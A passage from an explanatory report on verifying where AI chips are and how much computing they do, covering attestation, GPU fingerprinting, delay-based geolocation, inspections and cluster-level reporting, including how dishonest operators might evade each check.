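The tradeoff for this speed is that neither POE nor TEE Anchor checks the host software. Rezabek and colleagues point out that, with POE alone, a malicious provider could run a modified hypervisor on properly endorsed hardware. They suggest using POE to identify machines and DCEA to check their software.

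All three designs identify the server's main processor, not the GPU. TEE Anchor's method should also work for GPUs, since Nvidia's report contains a unique device number that an organisation could certify. The regulator would then have one certificate for the GPU and another for its host, but would still need approved software on the host to confirm that the two are connected.

### A registry of machines and sites

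POE and TEE Anchor let one organisation vouch for a machine. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose members include several blockchain companies, instead keeps a shared public registry of which processors are at which sites. According to zkVerify (2025), itself a member, members can add entries but not erase them. Several members check and sign each entry, and none can change the registry alone.

Registering a machine takes a lot of work. Sakurai lists measures such as members witnessing the machine in person, tamper-evident radio tags and DCEA evidence, followed by a majority vote. Sakurai presents this as a disadvantage compared with TEE Anchor, where an organisation signs its own certificates. For a regulator, the extra work may be worthwhile because the evidence doesn't come only from the owner.

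A registry entry shows where a machine was when the members checked it. The owner could move the machine later, and its processor would keep the same number. The tamper-evident tag could reveal the move, but only if someone keeps monitoring the tag.

### A key that only the same machine can derive

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) detects relay by testing whether two protected programs can derive the same key. It is designed to attest an ordinary program that uses an SGX enclave, a small TEE that protects only part of an application. Attestation normally covers the enclave but not the program that calls it, and a malicious program could relay evidence from an honest machine running the same software.

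SGX lets an enclave derive a "sealing key" that depends on both the processor and the enclave's identity. Two enclaves signed by the same developer can derive the same key if they run on the same machine. On different machines, they get different keys. PRA-TLS uses this as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to the application's enclave.
2. The enclave passes the nonce to a trusted monitoring program on the host.
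3. The monitoring program measures the application and asks the TPM to sign the evidence. It also has its own enclave encrypt the nonce with the sealing key.
4. The application's enclave encrypts the same nonce with the key it derived itself. It forwards the evidence only if the results match.

If the application sends the request to another machine, that machine's enclave derives a different key and the results don't match. Sasaki and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that, like ProVerif, searches for attacks on protocols. Tamarin found no successful relay.

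The median connection took 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.758 milliseconds for ordinary TLS. Generating a new RSA key for the certificate took about 171 milliseconds of this. The delay would matter to a busy web service but not to a regulator collecting one report an hour.

Sasaki and colleagues' assumptions are a more serious problem for chip monitoring. They trust the host's Linux kernel and the monitoring program to remain intact after startup, and they exclude attacks that move the TPM to another machine. An AI operator could violate both assumptions, because it administers the kernel and can open the server.

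PRA-TLS also has no equivalent for a GPU and its host, which don't share a sealing key. A server manufacturer could perhaps install a shared secret in both during assembly, but would need a secure way to replace the secret whenever a GPU failed.

### Identifying a GPU by its physical differences

Fingerprinting identifies a chip without a stored key. Chips of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is imperfect, and software can measure some of these differences. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used small variations in speed between a GPU's execution units to distinguish otherwise identical devices through a web browser, raising the concern that websites could track people this way. Tee and Happel want to use the same kind of difference to identify AI chips during location checks.

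Their program makes the many processing units inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the value it finds, which reveals the order in which the units reached the counter. This order varies between GPUs but is fairly consistent on the same GPU.

To prevent replay, the verifier sends a random number called a seed, which determines which threads race and how long they wait. A different seed produces a different fingerprint. Before the GPU is sold, someone runs the program with many seeds and stores the fingerprints. Later, the verifier sends one of these seeds, compares the answer with the stored fingerprints, and never uses that seed again.

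Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs with two seeds and ten runs per seed, a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the stored record and two as test cases. They then looked for the closest stored fingerprint:

| Method | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One test run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two test runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

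They also ran 16 seeds on eight of the GPUs and found that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

Weekly checks over five years would require 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, registering a GPU would take about 100 minutes, which seems practical. But the seeds would have to remain secret, because an operator that obtained the list could record every answer in advance and then move the GPU.

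The accuracy figures don't yet show that the method would work for a regulator. The test always chose the closest of 24 known GPUs, whereas a regulator would also have to reject unregistered GPUs and software imitations. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would contain many more near matches, and Tee and Happel expect larger fleets to need more measurements. They haven't yet tested whether fingerprints survive ageing, transport, restarts or temperature changes.

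Nobody has shown that an operator couldn't imitate a GPU's fingerprint or calculate it faster than expected. Saving 1% of the 2.9 seconds would give the operator 29 milliseconds to relay the request to a distant site. Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some of them secret, so that an operator could never be sure it had defeated them all.

### Who could vouch for a machine

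Neither DCEA nor TEE Anchor helps if the organisation guarding the machine is the suspect. If an operator endorsed its own GPUs and then moved them, its certificates would remain valid and the regulator's software would accept them, so someone other than the operator has to endorse the GPUs.

The manufacturer is the easiest choice, because it already signs a certificate for every chip and knows the first buyer. But it doesn't know where the chip went after a resale, which is the main question in a smuggling case.

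An independent cloud provider could vouch for the machines it rents out. Google and Microsoft already offer partial versions of this. Flashbots, a blockchain research company involved in DCEA, explains that Google's certificates for virtual TPMs identify the customer's project and virtual machine, and that Microsoft issues attestation tokens through its own service. A verifier would have to support each company's format and trust its certificates.

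Both POE and TEE Anchor allow a regulator to sign endorsements itself after inspecting the machines. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a certifying authority could vouch for privately owned hardware using tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. An inspector would seal the server, sign a certificate valid for perhaps a year, and renew it only if the seal was intact.

The inspector also has to guard against a cuckoo attack. Parno warned that a third party that certifies TPMs still needs its own way to establish which TPM is in which machine. If an inspector reads a GPU's number through the operator's host software, the number could come from a GPU in another room. A label on the case is also unreliable, because the operator can replace it. It would be safer to remove at least a random sample of the GPUs and read their numbers in a computer that the inspector brought.

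A joint registry seems more acceptable for a treaty than certificates from either side's regulator. The registry could require signatures from both the state that owns the machine and a state that has inspected it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's majority vote would be a poor model, since a group of allied states could outvote a rival.

### Which defences survive a copied key

Endorsements from a trusted inspector solve the problem of operators vouching for themselves, but they don't prevent an operator from copying a key after the inspection. The defences differ in what happens next:

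| Defence | What it links | Whom the verifier trusts, besides the chip makers | If the operator has copied the machine's attestation key |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | A virtual machine and a TPM in a known data centre | The data centre's owner | The security proof no longer applies |
| POE and TEE Anchor | A processor's number and an organisation | The signer of the certificate | The copy passes until the certificate expires or the signer withdraws it |
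| Proof of Cloud registry | A processor's number and a site | A majority of members | The copy passes until members revoke the entry |
| PRA-TLS | Two enclaves on the same machine | The host's kernel and monitoring program | The operator can forge the enclave's report that the keys matched |
| GPU fingerprinting | An answer and a physical chip | Whoever keeps the stored fingerprints | The fingerprint still identifies the chip |

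POE, TEE Anchor and the registry still block the use of keys stolen from machines outside the list, but an operator under investigation can reach every machine on the list.

Fingerprinting is the only one of these defences that doesn't depend on a secret key, but it doesn't protect the figures in a compute report. An operator could forward the fingerprint request to the real GPU and use the copied key to sign a false operation count. The regulator would know that the GPU existed and was switched on, but not how much work it had done.

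A surprise inspection could expose the false count if the chip keeps a running total in protected memory. Suppose a GPU does 6.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a day for 30 days while a server with a copy of its key reports the GPU as idle. An inspector who reads the total directly from the chip will find about 2.1 × 10²¹ unreported operations, unless the operator has also altered the meter.

The inspector wouldn't have to check every chip. If an operator has falsified the reports of 1,000 GPUs out of 100,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

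## Measuring a chip's location by signal delay

An inspector who reads a GPU's serial number and seals its server knows where the GPU is on the day of the visit, but the operator could later break the seal and ship the GPU abroad. Between visits, a verifier can time how long the chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds (ms) is at most 300 km away.

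Trusted servers at known places, called landmarks, measure the signal delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates two problems that landmarks could solve: finding a chip without knowing in advance where it might be, and confirming only that it isn't in a restricted country. IAPS considers the second much easier and thinks software alone could do it on chips in the near future.

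### From a timed answer to a distance

A check with one landmark works like this:

1. The landmark draws a nonce, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its attestation key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the answer arrives.
4. The landmark checks the signature and the device number, then converts the time into a maximum distance.

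The nonce prevents the chip from answering early. A slow answer proves very little, since it could come from a distant chip or a nearby one on a congested network. The check can therefore only show that the chip is no farther away than the claimed location allows, as Grunewald explained to Transformer.

The formula follows from adding up the parts of the round trip. Let d be the straight-line distance, v the speed of the signal, T the measured time and p the time that the chip spends on its answer. The nonce needs at least d/v to reach the chip, and the answer needs at least d/v to return, so

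T ≥ 2d/v + p

and therefore

d ≤ v(T − p)/2.

Suppose an answer takes 12 ms and the verifier allows 2 ms for signing. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per ms, so the chip is at most 200 × (12 − 2)/2 = 1,000 km away. If the verifier allows no time for signing and uses the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per ms, the limit becomes 300 × 12/2 = 1,800 km.

The verifier could also assume a lower speed than 200 km per ms, because internet cables rarely run straight and every router adds a little delay. The table shows what each assumption does to the same 12 ms answer:

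| Assumed speed | Limit with 2 ms allowed for signing | Limit with nothing allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 133 km per ms (a typical internet route) | 670 km | 800 km |
| 200 km per ms (straight fibre) | 1,000 km | 1,200 km |
| 300 km per ms (vacuum) | 1,500 km | 1,800 km |

Only the 1,800 km limit is safe against an operator with better equipment than the verifier expects, because it depends only on the speed of light and on the key being inside the chip. The operator might get the chip to sign in 0.5 ms instead of 2 ms, and might lease a microwave link, which carries signals at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip that answers in 12 ms could then be 300 × 11.5/2 = 1,725 km away, and a verifier that relied on the 1,000 km limit would be wrong by more than 700 km. However, a circle with a radius of 1,800 km covers more than three times the area of one with a radius of 1,000 km.

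Whether the larger circle matters depends on how far the landmark is from Chinese territory. Hainan, the nearest large piece of that territory to Kuala Lumpur, is about 1,900 km away, so a landmark in Kuala Lumpur that received an answer in 12 ms could rule out China even under the strictest assumptions. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need an answer in about 0.9 ms, including the time for the signature, to rule out China with the same certainty.

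### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark's limit is the radius of a circle around it on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. For example, if two landmarks are 2,000 km apart and have limits of 1,200 km and 1,000 km, the overlap on a flat map is a lens about 200 km wide and 910 km long. A third landmark off to one side could shorten the lens.

Landmarks help most when they surround the chip. If all of them are in the same direction, their circles overlap almost completely, so the extra ones add little. IAPS says that choosing where to put the landmarks is not trivial, and that any system would need regular revision as the world's communication patterns change. However, one nearby landmark may be enough to show that a chip isn't in a restricted country.

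The landmarks should also take turns sending nonces. If five send them at once and the chip can make only one signature at a time, the last landmark to get a reply measures a delay that includes the signing time for all five.

### Slow and variable signing

A few hundred milliseconds of signing time makes no difference to a weekly compute report, but it can ruin a location check. If the verifier makes no allowance for signing, every millisecond the chip spends on its answer adds 150 km to the upper limit on its distance from the landmark. A chip right beside the landmark that takes 50 ms to answer would have a limit of 7,500 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a signing time above 133 ms makes the strict limit useless. The signed reports that Vaccaro and colleagues timed on an emulated board took at least 280 ms.

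The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could ever sign. If signing takes between 40 and 50 ms, it can subtract 40 ms. When a signature takes 50 ms, the other 10 ms widen the distance limit by 1,500 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. If the verifier subtracted the average of 45 ms instead, a quick signature would make the chip appear up to 750 km closer than it was.

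Repeating the check helps with this variation. Each answer gives a valid limit on how far away the chip can be, so the verifier can make 100 attempts and keep the smallest limit. This also removes most of the effect of congestion.

A forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, suggests measuring the network delay separately from the delay of the cryptographic exchange, using an ordinary ping, a short message that a computer returns automatically. This works if the operator is honest. But because a ping isn't signed, a dishonest operator could put a cheap computer near the landmark to answer the pings while the real chip handles the cryptographic exchange from another country. The verifier therefore needs some way to tie the cryptographic exchange to the ping.

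Timing a TLS handshake carries a similar risk. A second proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with seven professors of networking and security, has the chip authenticate itself over TLS. But the TLS connection to a current GPU ends in the host, so timing the handshake alone would measure the distance to the host. To measure the distance to the GPU, the landmark has to time an answer that only the GPU could have produced.

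### Distance bounding

Brands and Chaum solved the problem of the slow signature in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993). Their protocol has a fast exchange that the verifier times and a slow one that it doesn't:

1. The chip picks a series of secret random bits. It sends the verifier a commitment, a value like a hash that fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier sends one random bit. The chip compares it with its own first secret bit and immediately returns 0 if they are the same or 1 if they differ. The verifier times this answer. The two repeat the step for every secret bit.
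3. The chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange. The verifier checks that the bits match the commitment and the answers. Nobody times this step.

An accomplice closer to the verifier would have to guess each answer, because it would have to reply before the real chip's answer could arrive. Each guess would be right half the time, so the chance of guessing all the answers correctly over 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The signature at the end proves that the timed answers came from the chip with the right key.

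Special-purpose hardware could compare two bits in nanoseconds, and an error of one nanosecond changes the distance by only 15 cm. Internet delays vary by far more than a nanosecond, so this precision would be wasted there, and sending single bits would be inefficient. A practical version could send a long random number in one packet and have the chip combine it with a secret using a fast keyed hash. If the chip answered in 0.1 ms, the answering time would add only 15 km to the strict limit, compared with 7,500 km for a signature that takes 50 ms.

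In a known attack on distance bounding, a device programmed to cheat gives its secret bits to an accomplice near the verifier, lets the accomplice answer the timed questions, and then signs the record itself. AI chips are less exposed to this attack than most devices because, even if the operator is dishonest, the chip runs the manufacturer's firmware, which wouldn't reveal the bits. The operator would have to break into the chip to get them, and an operator who could do that could also copy the attestation key and place an entire false chip near the landmark.

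Current GPUs can't do this with Nvidia's attestation function. An H100 takes a nonce and returns a complete signed report, with no quick response in between. Ordinary software on the GPU's main processing units could respond fast enough, but outside confidential mode the operator could read the software's secret and copy it to another machine. The quick response therefore has to come from the chip's security processor, and only Nvidia can sign new firmware for it. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a firmware update would be enough to add location checks to existing chips. That is plausible for the simple timed-signature check, but distance bounding would first require measuring how much the security processor's response time varies when messages pass through the driver and the host.

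### Added delay

Adding delay is the easiest way to interfere, since the operator only has to hold each message briefly on its own network. But added delay can only make the chip look farther away. A longer time gives a larger circle, so every circle still contains the true location.

Suppose a smuggler has moved a GPU from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. Even over a perfectly straight link at the speed of light, a signal from the landmark in Kuala Lumpur would take nearly 17 ms to reach the GPU and return. The GPU used to answer that landmark within 3 ms. The smuggler cannot match that time from Shenzhen and can only claim that the network has become slow.

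Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that an operator can send pings through proxy networks with relative ease. A proxy can defeat a lookup of the chip's internet address, but the maximum distance calculated from the delay still holds, because the message has to travel from the proxy to the chip and back. A proxy can make the chip seem closer only if it can sign the nonce itself, with a key that the operator has copied from the chip.

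Added delay does more damage if the verifier tries to estimate the exact location. Some methods assume that a longer time means a greater distance, so an operator that adds the right delay to each landmark's messages can push the estimate towards a place of its choice. Gill, Ganjali and colleagues tested this in *Dude, Where's That IP?* (2010) and found that an attacker had to choose between placing the false location accurately and avoiding detection. Methods that also used information about the route did worse because they gave the attacker more to falsify. A verifier that expects cheating should therefore use only the maximum distances.

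The circle may still be so large that it includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. The verifier has to treat such an unresolved location as suspicious, because otherwise adding delay would always be enough to avoid suspicion. IAPS's list of suspicious cases includes chips whose location a verifier can't estimate accurately, chips that have stopped reporting, and chips that seem to be in the middle of an ocean. IAPS also suggests watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual delay, which may mean the chip has moved.

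Honest operators will sometimes fail under this rule. Data centres change their internet providers, and cables break. Repeating the check makes false alarms much rarer. If congestion spoiled nine attempts in ten at random, all of 50 attempts would fail only about 0.5% of the time. Real congestion can last for hours, so the verifier should spread the attempts over several days. (An attack that floods the landmarks with traffic could also make honest chips fail.)

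The response to a failed check matters as much as the rule that defines failure. The proposal based on interviews with professors would slow chips down after failed checks, and IAPS discusses "region locking", which disables a chip completely if nobody can verify its location. Either would be harsh if the check failed only because of a broken cable. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests the milder approach of using delay checks to find anomalies, then sending an inspector or requesting a video inspection.

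### Faster private routes

An operator can't send a signal faster than light, but it can send one faster than the verifier assumes the network allows. IAPS gives the example of dark fibre, unused cable that a company can lease for itself. Signals on this cable avoid congestion and indirect routing, so they cover the same distance faster than ordinary internet traffic.

A verifier that assumed signals travel 133 km per ms and allowed 2 ms for signing would conclude from the 12 ms answer that the chip was within 670 km. But even if signing took the full 2 ms, the chip could be 1,000 km away over a straight dark fibre or 1,500 km away over a microwave link.

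The defence is to assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, and to use more landmarks to make up for the larger circles. This may be more caution than the verifier needs against a small company that only wants to avoid a regulation. A verifier could also use both limits, accepting chips that pass the strict one and asking for more evidence about chips that pass only the looser one. Chips near a border would need this extra evidence much more often.

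### Corrupted calibration

A verifier that doesn't use the speed of light has to estimate signal speed, usually by timing messages between landmarks a known distance apart. An attacker who delays those messages can lower the estimate, which makes every chip seem closer.

Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and a message normally makes the round trip in 10 ms, or 200 km per ms. If a carrier working with the operator adds 5 ms, the measured speed falls to 133 km per ms, and the verifier reduces a chip's distance limit from 1,000 km to 670 km although nothing about the chip has changed.

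The allowance for signing has the same weakness. If the verifier measures signing times on the operator's own machines, the operator can slow signing during the test and speed it up later. Even if the operator is honest, a firmware update that makes signing faster would make the old allowance too large.

To prevent this, the verifier can measure signing times on chips it owns, repeat the measurements after every update, and use the fastest results from many pairs of landmarks. It could also stop relying on calibration and use only the strict limit, which needs no measured speed or allowance that an attacker could corrupt.

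### Dishonest landmarks

A landmark that reports a shorter time than it measured makes a distant chip look close. Signing the messages doesn't help, because the landmark would be signing its own false measurement. An attacker could also steal a landmark's key and run a copy of the landmark next to a smuggled chip, where the chip's answers would arrive almost immediately.

IAPS notes that landmarks are typically servers in the data centres of cloud providers or telecommunications companies. Some of those companies may also operate AI chips or carry an operator's traffic, which would increase this risk. Under a treaty, neither side would trust landmarks that only the other side controlled.

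The verifier can tolerate a few dishonest landmarks by not requiring all the circles to overlap. If at most two of seven landmarks are dishonest, it can define the chip's possible region as every point inside at least five circles. At least five circles come from honest landmarks and contain the chip's true location, so the region always includes it. If the chip is in China, two dishonest landmarks can't rule out China. This region is larger than the one where all seven circles overlap, even when every landmark is honest.

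*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2022) does without trusted landmarks. Randomly paired nodes in a network measure the signal delay between them, and the system checks each node's claimed location against the results. In simulations, it could filter out false timings when up to 20% of the nodes were malicious. An operator with thousands of machines might control more than 20% of a network that anyone can join, so a regulator would still want to decide who runs the landmarks.

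### False clocks

IAPS leaves open whether the chip or the landmark should start the exchange, and notes that the choice could affect security. If the chip starts, it can put the current time in its message, and the landmark can work out how long the message took. But if the chip's clock is 5 ms fast, the chip will appear 1,000 km closer over a fibre connection. The verifier would therefore need a trustworthy clock inside the chip and would have to keep it accurate to a fraction of a millisecond.

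Timing the round trip avoids this, because the landmark reads both times from its own clock. The clock only has to measure a short interval, so it doesn't need to show the right time of day. A clock that runs 0.01% fast or slow would change a 12 ms measurement by about a thousandth of a millisecond, which changes the distance estimate by less than 200 metres.

The verifier also shouldn't ask the host how long the chip took to sign. An operator that controls the host could report 10 ms when signing took 2 ms, and the chip would seem up to 1,200 km closer than it is.

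### Measured accuracy

Most measurements of accuracy come from studies of ordinary computers on the internet. Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, used overlapping circles much like those above, with speeds calibrated between landmarks. They treated each of a set of computers with known locations in turn as the target, with the others as landmarks. VerLoc's test used nodes of Nym, a network that hides who is communicating with whom.

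| Study | Computers | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Gueye and colleagues, western Europe | 42 | Under 25 km |
| Gueye and colleagues, United States | 95 | Under 100 km |
| Kohls and Diaz | Nodes of the Nym network | 60 km |

With a median error of 25 km, half of the estimates were off by more than that. The figures also describe how far the best estimate was from the true location when the target wasn't trying to deceive anyone, so they don't limit how large an error a cheating operator could cause. IAPS gives a much wider range for delay-based methods, from about 10 to 1,000 km depending on the algorithm and the circumstances.

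CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, puts the accuracy of ping-based checks at about 50 miles (80 km). This is believable as a typical error in a region with many landmarks, but guaranteeing that accuracy would require the whole round trip, including the chip's signature, to take no more than 0.53 ms.

The most relevant internet study is *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), by Weinberg, Cho and colleagues. It timed signals to 2,269 servers belonging to seven commercial proxy services, which sell customers an apparent location in another country and so have a reason to misstate where their servers are. A third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. This is good evidence that delay can show whether a machine is in the country claimed, though often not for every machine tested. Unlike a chip smuggler,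 the proxy companies apparently weren't trying to defeat the timing.

There is less evidence for AI chips. According to Transformer, companies already use the technique commercially, and developers have demonstrated it for AI security on Nvidia's H100. The demonstrations make it likely that an H100 can answer a landmark with a signature that proves its identity, but they don't show how large the location error would be for a GPU in a busy Malaysian data centre, behind a firewall, whose owner wants the check to fail. Before relying on the method there, a regulator would want to see the number of landmarks, the spread of signing times and the error at several known sites, both with and without an attacker on the local network.

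### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

Satellite positioning is far more precise, with GPS accurate to about 3 metres under good conditions and about 100 metres in most others. But a receiver needs a clear view of the sky, so a server in a data centre would need an external antenna, through which the operator could feed it any signal. IAPS estimates that equipment for faking GPS signals costs about $200. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation data, which makes it hard to invent a false signal, but an attacker can still record genuine signals in one place and replay them in another.

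Looking up the location of a chip's internet address costs almost nothing, but an operator can defeat the check just as cheaply by sending the chip's traffic through a server in the country where the chip is supposed to be. Weinberg and colleagues found that commercial lookup databases tended to agree with the locations proxy companies advertised for their servers, including the false ones. Methods that use nearby mobile phone masts or wifi routers are accurate to between 50 and 500 metres in good conditions, but they rely on insecure infrastructure and usually need an antenna on the chip.

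IAPS thinks these methods may be good enough for a company that is very worried about being caught, for example because it depends on a regulator's goodwill, but advises against relying on them alone for advanced AI chips. They may still be useful alongside a delay check. If a chip reports GPS coordinates in Kuala Lumpur but takes 40 ms to answer the landmark there, the verifier has a reason to look more closely.

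### Ping checks compared with inspections

An alternative to measuring signal delay is to send someone to check where the chip is. In 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the two methods in a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

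CSET considered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation by satellite, network or ping. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than the ping-based system in any scenario. CSET recommends a ping-based system plus a small number of inspections, and Feldgoise thinks inspections are especially useful for following up on a suspicious result.

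The result is impressively consistent across many scenarios, but all of them rely on the same assumption, so they don't test it. Feldgoise says that ping-based checks have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He expects them to help mainly by producing leads for investigators and by forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion.

IAPS thinks a delay-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Its *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited large sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 an inspection.

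| | Delay-based checks | Inspections of a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under $1 million over several years | About $2.5 million a year |
| Time to notice a missing chip | Hours or days, if checks are daily | Up to six months, with 95% probability |
| Can examine a chip that is switched off | No | Yes |

These estimates support CSET's ranking, although the two costs don't cover exactly the same work. Price also seems a poor reason to skip inspections, since IAPS calculates that $2.5 million is about 0.005% of the cost of buying a million chips.

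A stronger argument for pings is that they can reveal a missing chip sooner. A shell company that plans to disappear can do so well within six months. By one estimate Tavenner cites, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, so a six-month delay could let many chips through.

Inspectors can also be deceived or corrupt, which the cost figures don't reflect. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* describes a US case in which smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Companies often leave the checks to local salespeople, who have an interest in further sales, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with the smugglers. A ping check would have exposed the dummies, because an empty server can't sign a nonce. But a server with a copied key could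 pass a ping check, while an honest inspector with the right equipment could notice that the real GPU was gone.

### Remote users and chips that are switched off

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. In Hoefer's example, a GPU in Singapore might be serving a US company's customers in the region or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The landmark would measure the same delay in both cases.

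Chinese companies can rent computing from data centres abroad and use it over the internet. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI computing. All of those chips could be where their export licences say they should be, so checking their location would not reveal who rents them. A regulator needs customer records for that.

Location checks also can't find a chip that is switched off. IAPS notes that they reveal little about chips in transit or in storage before installation. Smugglers usually divert chips at this stage, so a diverted chip may never go online in the country where it was supposed to stay. A regulator could require each chip to answer a landmark within, say, 60 days of export, but during that time the regulator would have only the shipping documents.

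Once a chip stops responding, its last successful check soon stops being good evidence of where it is. A GPU that answered from Kuala Lumpur on Monday could be almost anywhere in the world by Wednesday. It might still be in the same rack with a failed power supply, or it might be running in a Chinese data centre whose firewall blocks the landmarks. The landmarks would receive no answer in either case.

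## Reports from clusters, and the links between chips

To work out the size of a training run, a regulator has to know which chips worked together and whether any are missing from the reports, not just where each chip is and how many operations it has done.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The first is to check that declared work is what the operator claims. The second is to check that there is no undeclared work, in known or hidden data centres. Correct reports from single chips help mainly with the first task.

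The network under attack here is the data centre's internal network, which the operator runs. Few devices on it can map the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a host processor can detect the connections of its own server, and a switch can detect only the devices directly attached to it. Management software can show the complete arrangement, but the operator controls that software too.

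### A cluster of four chips

Suppose an operator trains a model on chips A, B, C and D for 30 days but declares only A, B and C. Each chip does 6.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, or about 2.1 × 10²¹ over the run. The regulator adds up three correct reports and gets 6.2 × 10²¹ operations, but the true total is 8.3 × 10²¹.

The regulator would know from a registry that D exists, and from D's own running total that it was busy all month. But the operator could say that D was answering customers' questions, so the regulator also needs to know whether D's work went into the model.

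The links between the chips can settle this. In a common form of training, each chip works on its own share of the data and calculates gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's weights. The chips then average their gradients, update the model and start the next step. If D took part, its gradients must have reached at least one of the other three chips.

### Encrypted cluster formation

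Under the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) proposal, a guarantee processor in each AI chip's tamper-proof enclosure would let only declared chips exchange data. In the most robust version, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe in *Part II* of their series on the proposal, the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the chip. They call a component in this position an interlock.

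A cluster then forms in seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, by device number.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this list to find its own recipients.
3. It obtains the recipients' public keys. It can ask an outside authority, which also signs an approval, or look them up in a stored table.
4. It generates a random session key for the data it will send.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it.
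6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval too.
7. They use the session key to decrypt the data that follows.

If the guarantee processors use the outside authority in step 3, the regulator receives the list of members before the work starts. The authority can also limit the bandwidth or duration of the connections.

Only the intended recipient can read the session key in step 5, because only that device has the matching private key. The published steps include less detail on authenticating the sender. Anyone can obtain B's public key, so an attacker on the data-centre network could send B its own session key and pose as A. To prevent this, the sender should sign the message, including the recipient's device number and a nonce, so that nobody can redirect or reuse the message.

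Each chip uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. If chip A sends data to chips B and C, both hold A's key, so an operator that has broken into C can read A's messages to B and forge new ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that A occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of what it has sent, which would expose the forgeries.

The encryption itself seems to require little computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. For PCIe, the link to the host, they estimate 0.5%. Dedicated circuits, which modern network cards already have, could do the encryption instead. However, some network switches add up gradients as they pass through, and these switches would need their own guarantee processors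 to decrypt the data.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for an outside developer to add an interlock. But the card carries traffic between servers or racks, while GPUs in the same server or rack can exchange data over NVLink, so an interlock in the card would have to treat all the GPUs behind it as a single unit.

### Counting operations across the cluster

With an interlock on each chip, the operator in the example has four ways to use D:

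| What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds D to the list | D receives the session keys, and its operations count towards the total |
| Connects D without listing it | D can't read the other chips' data, and they reject whatever it sends |
| Brings in D's results as ordinary data | The interlocks log the hash and size of unexplained outside data |
| Breaks into C and uses it to pass on D's results | C presents D's work as its own, and the total is too low |

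In the first case, the chips keep a separate count for every source, because a single running tally would count some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back with a count of 3,000. If the first chip added this to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. Separate counts of 2,000 and 1,000 give the correct total of 3,000.

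The third method leaves a conspicuous record if D works alongside the others. The gradients for a model with 10 billion weights take up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. Over 10,000 training steps, the operator would have to explain 200 terabytes of outside data. (Compression could reduce this considerably.)

An operator could avoid most of that traffic by training on D first and bringing in only the finished weights, a single 20-gigabyte file. An auditor could inspect the file, but Petrie and Aarne also suggest a check that doesn't require seeing its contents. The interlock would accept outside data only if an auditor, or a public blockchain, had recorded its hash months earlier. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and the delay were three months, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take at least 30 months.

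The last method is the most serious. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised chips could pass averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. C could therefore hide a whole second cluster as easily as it hides D. If breaking into a chip is difficult but possible, compromising a few chips takes the operator far less work than falsifying the meter on every chip.

### Encryption on current Nvidia hardware

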